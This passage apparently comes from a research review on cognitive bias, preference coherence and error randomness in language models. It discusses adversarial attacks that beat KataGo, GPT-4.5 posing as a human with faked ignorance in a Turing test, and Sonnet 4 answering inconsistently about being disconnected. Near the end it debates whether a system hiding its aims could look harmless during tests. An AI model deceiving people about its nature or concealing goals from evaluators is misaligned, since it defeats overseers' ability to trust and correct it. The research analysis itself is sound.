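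Itzhak and colleagues do not identify what in pretraining produces the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment can't tell which is responsible. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which is weak evidence that the text is the source. The biases are innate in the sense that they are present before instruction training, but the instructions in this experiment did not target any bias, and more targeted training might still remove them.

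### Is a bias always a fault?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove cognitive biases. Most people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. But a doctor may choose the more hopeful wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up information that the numbers don't include.

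Their second objection is that correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is. A self-driving car with an omission bias may stay on course and hit three pedestrians when it could swerve and hit one. A car without the bias would swerve, but people disagree about whether swerving is right.

Both points are good reasons not to treat a low bias score as proof of good judgement. They apply less well to the habit of answering "no". Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in language models, but a model with this habit can give two people opposite advice because one of them asked the question the other way round. No view about ethics would recommend that, because the advice is inconsistent whatever the right answer is.

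### Strong chess and human chess

Games make it easier to compare capability with human-like error, because every move is recorded and a strong program can rate it. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) began by testing whether a weakened chess program plays like a weaker human. They limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and used each version to predict human players' moves on Lichess.

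At almost every level of human skill, one of the strongest versions of the chess engine Stockfish best predicted players' moves, even though it played far better than they did. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from a beginner. Leela, an open version of AlphaZero, predicted human moves better than the limited versions of Stockfish, but it was about equally accurate for players of all levels, so it wasn't capturing what distinguishes a novice from an expert.

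The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games instead of games against itself. It chooses the move that a human would probably play, without any search. They trained nine versions, each on players of similar skill, and each version was most accurate for players near its own level. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia matches the human move more often than other engines do, and more than half the time, although players have over 30 legal moves per turn on average.

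Maia also learned several human habits. It chooses captures and checks over quieter moves more often than Leela does, and it makes fewer moves at the sides of the board. People tend to overlook backward moves, but *Modeling the Centaur* found no sign of this in Maia. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all levels of skill with a single model. It predicts human moves better than the original, and its advantage is clearest on errors and blunders. Bad moves are still harder to predict than good ones, so human error in chess seems to be partly systematic and partly random.

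Chess therefore shows that a program's strength doesn't determine whether it makes human-like mistakes. Stockfish is far stronger than any person and doesn't make people's characteristic mistakes, while Maia makes many of them because its builders trained it to predict human moves. Maia plays without search, but that can't explain the difference by itself, since Ruoss and colleagues' much stronger network, trained on Stockfish's scores, also plays without search. What the network learns to predict matters more. This fits the idea that language models get human-like biases from human text, although a chess program learns a much narrower task.

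### A blind spot in Go

A system that avoids the mistakes people make can still make others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it. But it learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late.

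The attack could still win even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the programs shared the weakness.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a revised attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attack, using a larger and longer ring, won 56% of its games against a later version that examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the training probably reduced the weakness without removing it. The researchers also found an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones.

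This result matters for Omohundro's claim that competition will remove a machine's exploitable weaknesses. KataGo's developers knew exactly what was wrong and had examples of opponents exploiting it, which are close to ideal conditions for fixing a weakness. After two rounds of training, an opponent could still find a gap. The failure concerns skill at a game, not conflicting preferences, but it suggests that identifying a weakness is not enough to remove it. It also shows that a system's average strength is a poor guide to its worst mistake. Almost any human opponent would lose to KataGo, so ordinary games did not reveal the blind spot.

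### Mistakes on purpose

A machine can also make human mistakes deliberately. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that perfect arithmetic would give the machine away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game could add mistakes designed to confuse the judge. In the sample conversation in his paper, the answer to an addition problem comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

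Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 284 people, about half of them students. Each judge had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without a character and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

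| Machine | Judges chose it as the human, no character | Judges chose it as the human, with character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | – |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, it convinced judges that it was human more often than the real people did. The judges' explanations help show why a knowledgeable model might do badly without the character. Many judged by style, and some took a typing error as a sign of a human. One chose a witness because it didn't know something that any AI should know. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most likely to be correct. Ignorance was therefore a fairly good sign of a real person, so pretending not to know things could help a model pass.

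The two versions of GPT-4.5 had the same weights and differed only in their instructions, so the experiment shows how easily a builder can change whether a system seems human. It doesn't show how much faked ignorance contributed to GPT-4.5's success, because the character also changed the model's apparent age, manner and vocabulary. When a capable model gives a wrong answer in conversation, it may be a real error or part of a character the model is playing, and the two look the same.

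## Do the preferences of language models fit together?

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether a single set of preferences could have produced all of a language model's choices, with conflicting results. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models to see whether the more capable ones are also more coherent. One group also compared models with reasoning switched on and off, which shows how much a developer can change a model's coherence.

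### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these events and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the events in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

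They then fitted a utility scale to the answers. Every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which represents how much the model's valuation fluctuates. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the scale into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the parrot's average is one point above a coffee mug's and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

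A scale with 500 adjustable averages and variances might fit past answers without predicting new ones, so Mazeika and colleagues tested it on pairs they had left out of the fit. The scale correctly predicted which outcome the model would choose more often for 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Loops of preference also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and more capable models came closer to valuing gambles as the expected-utility formula requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

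Two features of the method make models look more coherent. Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options hides the order effects that Wasson and colleagues counted as inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option, for example, looks indifferent between the two. Also, a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't show a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, though they admit that decisiveness alone could reflect an arbitrary arrangement of preferences.

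One of their results also fits poorly with full coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum due in *t* months is worth its amount divided by 1 + *kt*. Larger models fitted this curve better. If *k* is 0.1, $1,500 in a year is worth 1,500/2.2 = $682 today, so an agent following the curve takes $1,000 now. If both payments are five years further away, the $1,000 is worth $143 and the $1,500 is worth $183, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Once the five years have passed, it will switch to the $1,000, although it has learned nothing new. They asked only about choices at single moments, so they didn't observe any model reversing itself, but an agent that kept applying this curve would do so.

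### Investments, countries and policies

Later studies found the same kind of consistency in other choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and their risk. The models' choices were transitive, or very nearly so, and the models avoided investments that were worse in both respects.

The models did less well when something irrelevant changed. Moving an investment to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so these shifts changed the model's choice only when two options were nearly equal. The investments were also easier to rank than parrots and property rights, because each was described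 by two numbers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved among particular nationalities, religions or animal species. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of 28 cases. The basic finding therefore doesn't depend on one research group or one list of outcomes.

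### Seven steps up a ladder

A scale that fits a fixed list of outcomes might fail when someone changes the outcomes slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the 2025 list and turned each into a ladder of versions from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the most severe version at step 1 to the mildest at step 7, with the original statement at step 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was better than the one below. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

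They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, in 20 trials per pair. The win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement. Making a statement better should never make it lose more often to the same rival, so the seven win rates should satisfy *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇. The researchers call this strict monotonicity. Here are two possible curves, with the number of wins out of 20 at each step:

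| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Curve that fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The first curve rises all the way from 10% to 90%. The second differs only at step 5, where the statement wins one fewer time than at step 4, and that single dip is enough to make the curve fail. With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

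For the six models tested both ways, the table gives this score and the share of curves in which the win rate followed the steps clearly enough to rule out chance.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
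| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized model without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost nine points. Larger models didn't consistently do better. Mini beat the full-sized model in both settings, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

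When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model's preferences can therefore form the kind of loop that a money pump exploits, in which it prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but still chooses B over the improved A.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom and most coherent about life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But the study had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few oddly worded statements could also explain the pattern.

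### What the strict test overcounts

A pass rate of 58.6% can result even when most steps are right, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps up go the right way. If dips occurred independently, GPT-5.4 would reach that rate by getting about 91% of the steps right. Seven different win rates in random order would pass once in 5,040 attempts on average.

Some dips may also be due to chance. Suppose two neighbouring steps are equally attractive and each wins half the time. In 20 independent trials of each, the higher step would win fewer than the lower one about 44% of the time. The real effect of chance was probably smaller, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found that most win rates were close to 0 or 100%. They also acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart. A dip between two such steps reflects the ladder more than the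 model's values.

The models do much better on more forgiving measures. Averaged over all 16 set-ups, the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. Knowing the step also helped to predict held-out choices in about 95% of ladders. The strict and forgiving measures differed most for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, but rising curves fitted its win rates better than those of most other models. The researchers took its win rates directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

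The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model rejects a statement in every trial, however good the statement becomes, the statement's win rate stays at zero and so never falls. Rejecting it every time may be sensible when the rival is far better, but the curve doesn't show whether the model keeps the steps in order. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of curves with a clear trend. Reasoning reduced that share in all six models in the table. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided answers, which flatten the curves.

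### Why a good fit can hide reversals

The high accuracy of the fitted scales is compatible with the failures on the ladders because the two tests score different things. The accuracy test measures only whether a scale predicts which outcome the model chooses more often. For the failing curve above, a smoothly rising scale could correctly predict that the statement loses at steps 1 to 3 and wins at steps 6 and 7, but the strict test gives the same curve no credit.

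Most pairs in a long list are also easy to order. A model could compare 100 outcomes in pairs, always choosing correctly when two are more than five places apart and guessing otherwise. It would guess on only 485 of the 4,950 pairs, so the correct scale would predict about 95% of its choices, even though the model couldn't reliably put any two neighbours in order.

The findings about size may differ partly because the groups tested different models. The 2025 study included some very weak ones, the smallest with half a billion weights. Coherence could rise as models become competent and then level off. It would have to level off early, since Ministral, a recent model with 3 billion weights, passed the ladder test about as often as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

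### One noisy ranking or several?

Fitted scales treat occasional contradictions as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise is enough. If a chooser has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, a wider gap in the ranking must produce a choice at least as one-sided. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, when *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) are both at least one half,

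*p*(A, C) ≥ max( *p*(A, B), *p*(B, C) ).

The researchers gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the answers violated the rule by more than a single ranking with this kind of noise could plausibly explain. The answers were still inconsistent when the researchers looked only at a single wording in a single order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

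This result doesn't quite refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, because that formula lets the noise differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.9, the formula predicts that A beats B 99% of the time but beats C only 84% of the time, which breaks the rule with just one ranking. But the formula can't produce a loop like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

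Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may decide each answer. A model that followed Alice's, Bob's or Carol's ranking at random for each answer would have circular preferences like those of the company board, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two times in three. Mixtures of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the isotopes and the runaway car. For the car dilemmas, it took the equivalent of about four rankings to describe the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, and one to describe those of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Answers collected from people took between two and three, including a common ranking that protected children and pregnant women and a rarer one that protected people of high status.

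A model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. In the task about cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so this looks like confusion about a fact. Mixtures of rankings also can't fully explain the inconsistencies, which appeared even in the nine of 28 combinations of model and task where the fit found a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

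### Prices that don't add up

A choice between two options shows which one is preferred, but not by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. The price of the second room should then be able to rise by $60 before the traveller would be equally happy with either. If the model estimates that increase at $20 when asked for it directly, no single set of values fits its answers.

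Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to cancel out most of the random variation. Five of the six models were inconsistent in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth was inconsistent in four. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' answers by 2–6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite options.

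The models were guessing someone else's preferences, so their answers don't show what the models themselves prefer. The answers do show that a model can rank options fairly consistently without assigning them consistent amounts, as in the investment study. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, whose stated prices also depend on how a question is framed. For simple orderings, the paper cites research finding that people rarely violate transitivity seriously once random variation is taken into account.

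### Do stated preferences affect what a model does?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking could be only a pattern in how a model answers questions about rankings. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking extends beyond choices between "A" and "B", but the open-ended answers are still stated preferences.

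Zhou and Ackerman tested whether their seven models would be motivated to do better work for outcomes they had ranked higher. They asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each task was a competition, and the models were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't know about the outcomes, compared the two entries.

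The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. A task counted as showing a clear effect for a given model only if the result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

| First version, compared with second | Wins for the first version | Clear improvement |
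|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 cases |
| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% | – |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for their win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large average effect is unlikely. An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they had not already been doing their best. They also took some account of the promised outcome, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

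The null result could occur whether or not a model has preferences. A conscientious translator may care a great deal which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for all of them. Likewise, a model that developers have trained to help its users might have real preferences about the world but a stronger one for doing each task properly. It may also treat the promised funding as fiction, and respond to harmful causes only because developers have trained it to avoid them. The experiment does show that a high score on held-out choices is not enough to predict what a model will work for.

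The link between preference and action may be stronger when the action is a choice about the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Training can also change a model's stated ranking without making its behaviour match. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But on open-ended questions, the model named its own highest-ranked outcome 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards.

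## Do more capable systems fail in more random ways?

A model's mistakes, like its preferences, can be consistent or inconsistent. A model that makes the same mistake on every attempt could be following a wrong rule or pursuing a wrong goal. If the mistakes differ each time, it is hard to say that the model is pursuing anything. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that failures are more likely to be erratic as intelligence grows. He was responding to the common worry that advanced AI would pursue some unintended goal with great skill and persistence. Most of the evidence on his proposal is correlational and compares systems of different sizes. Some of it concerns engineering methods for making a given model's answers more consistent.

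### Are smarter things more of a mess?

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory of intelligence holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. He tested it with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports again alongside new experiments. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters didn't know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent were mostly ranked as less coherent.

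The opinions of eleven people are weak evidence, and the wording of the question makes them hard to interpret. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A critic writing as RobertM discussed the survey and the later experiments in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). One commenter on the post pointed out that the first two descriptions suggest something with one simple goal, so a thermostat would count as more coherent than Google.

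But an entity can have many goals without working against them. The commenter's example of self-undermining behaviour is a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment without trying another approach. The survey doesn't show whether its raters saw intelligent entities as self-defeating or only as complicated. Another commenter thought the raters had noticed something real, and that Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable now.

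### Splitting an error in two

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They used a standard result from statistics that divides the average squared error of repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the random share of the total:

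error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if every attempt gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if the answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose two models estimate the number of seats in a hall that has 100. Each model gives two different answers equally often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 108 and 112 | 95 and 107 |
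| Average answer | 110 | 101 |
| Bias² | 10² = 100 | 1² = 1 |
| Variance | 2² = 4 | 6² = 36 |
| Total error | 104 | 37 |
| Error-incoherence | 4% | 97% |

Model B has about a third of Model A's error, but almost all of Model B's error is random. A model with high error-incoherence can therefore still be the more accurate one, because error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is random, not its total error.

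If a test is scored only as pass or fail and a model passes it with probability *p*, the model's error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed.

The measure is less intuitive on multiple-choice questions. With squared error, a model that picks one of four options at random has an error-incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer, a quarter for each option, is also far from correct. A model that reports a probability of 25% for each option every time scores 0 because it never varies, so its uncertainty counts as consistent error. Hägele and colleagues measure the distance between probabilities differently in their main results, but they found the same broad patterns with squared error.

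### Thirty attempts at every question

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of model from the open Qwen3 family. Developers have since released much stronger models. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions; the MMLU exam; SWE-bench, which uses automatic tests to check a model's repairs to real software; and a set of questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the examples shown before each question, so some of the scatter in the answers reflects changes in the prompt.

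Errors were more random on questions that the models reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, errors were also more random when models took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the pattern on GPQA was nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. With few exceptions, the answers varied more after longer reasoning. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The reported results for the multiple-choice safety questions show a clearer pattern than the full data, because the researchers left out the sets that showed no noticeable trend.

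### Is length a cause or a symptom?

Models reason longer about harder questions, and their accuracy was lower on the questions with the longest reasoning. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question into those with more than the median amount of reasoning and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more random. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same result.

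This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors. A model that happens to start badly may reason for longer and also give an unusual answer. For some questions, short arguments may support only one answer, while long arguments can support several.

Another of their results suggests that long reasoning accompanies random errors more than it causes them. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, its accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors more random, a higher limit should have raised error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues think the higher limit probably helps models backtrack and correct themselves, but the companies don't publish how their limits work.

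They also suggest that random errors build up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors build up too, and in the simplest case they build up faster. Suppose each step adds a steady drift of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After one step, 99% of the squared error is random. After 100 steps, the drift has reached 10, so the squared bias and the variance are both 100. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is only 1,000, so the random share has fallen to 9%. For the random share to rise with length, something else has to happen, such as a chance choice early on that might send each attempt down a different path.

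### Larger models, mixed results

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their remaining errors on the easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. The same tendency appeared on GPQA and in two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3 didn't show it on MMLU.

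The effect of size was clearer in an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that descends in small steps of fixed length to the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of these descents and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict each next step as a string of digits. Each network then generated its own descents from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but size reduced their bias much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

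In this experiment, though, all the variance came from differences between starting points. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a second attempt from the same starting point would have followed exactly the same path. A network that always gives the same answer from the same starting point can therefore still have high error-incoherence, which makes the result hard to compare with a chatbot that gives different answers to the same science question.

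RobertM objected to the other half of the comparison, arguing that the smallest networks stop short because they lack the skill to continue, and that their bias is not evidence of whether they have the wrong goal. This seems right, and it applies beyond the toy task. A student who always forgets to carry the one is biased in the statistical sense but doesn't want to get sums wrong.

### What averaging can remove

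The simplest way to reduce random error is to combine several attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. Averaging nine of Model B's estimates of the seats would cut its variance from 36 to 4 and its total error from 37 to 5. For Model A, the total error would fall only from 104 to about 100.

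Random error is thus separable from a model's other abilities in the engineering sense, if a builder can run the extra attempts. A program can average 32 answers to an exam question, but the method is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be averaged.

Voting works in much the same way, and *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports how much it helps. The paper measures irrationality by "rational value risk", the average score of ideally rational answers minus the average score of the model's answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the paper sets the ideal score at 1, so the measure is one minus accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B had a rational value risk of 0.042 on a set of school mathematics problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems, which means only that it got 95.8% of the first set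 right and 11.5% of the second. Low accuracy on competition problems need not indicate irrationality, since most people can't solve them either and aren't considered irrational for it.

For open-ended conversation, the paper uses answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of ideal ones, and a language model as the judge. It therefore measures the gap between two models as rated by the judge, which may be one of the models tested. The gap was generally smaller when models judged their own answers, which suggests that they favour their own.

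On a standard set of mathematics problems, three small models made roughly half as many errors when they took the most common of 32 answers as when they used only two, so much of their error was random. Voting helped less on the competition problems. The models solved fewer than 10% of these, so the right answer was probably rarely the most common one. Their mistakes there might still have been random, but spread over many wrong answers.

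Lowering the temperature also removes some randomness. The paper concludes that this makes little difference, which was true for two of the three models. But the third, Llama-3.1-8B, had an error rate of 34% at temperature 0 and 53% at temperature 1.

### An argument about a word

RobertM's main complaint was that "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues' original name for their measure, suggests far more than they measured. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. By the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with variance 0.001 and bias 0.000001 is almost totally incoherent, even though it makes hardly any error.

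The argument that capable agents must have consistent goals also concerns a different kind of incoherence from the one this research measures. The fruit trader's circular preferences are incoherent in the economists' sense, but if the trader makes the same losing trades every time, its error-incoherence is zero. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences might score close to 1 if it makes random mistakes in acting on them. So even a firm finding that capable models make more random errors would be little evidence about whether their goals are consistent.

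RobertM also thought that the paper gave a misleading impression of its results on model size. In most of them, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM attributed some of the other increases to noise.

The research team posted two replies in the comments. In the first, the team agreed that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. It also listed two kinds of coherence it had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. In the second, the team apologised for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper. It argued that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the size results showed a clear link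 between intelligence and random error, and that only the language models gave mixed results. However, those two settings were the opinion survey and the toy task, which are the weakest evidence about how language models behave. The team's claim that the link with length is extremely robust was better supported.

In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the new term "error incoherence" and fairly describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The paper's abstract also uses the term, but it still emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent.

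The two sides also disagreed about what random errors imply for the future. One commenter defended the team's reasoning, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like a program that learned to run to the right in a video game when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Random failures are therefore some evidence against a strong but mistaken goal, though the commenter called this evidence extremely weak. RobertM replied that a system hiding its real aims could look harmless and erratic during a test. The team answered that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true once the system acts on its aims, but as long as it behaves well, a test can record only its unintentional mistakes.

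Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and among all possible systems that do this, a vanishingly small share optimise one fixed goal. RobertM replied with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers train systems rather than picking them at random, and training has clearly produced grammar. The team accepted the comparison and said their point was that every such property takes work to produce. But then the argument gives no reason to think consistency will be harder to train than grammar was.

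### Longer tasks

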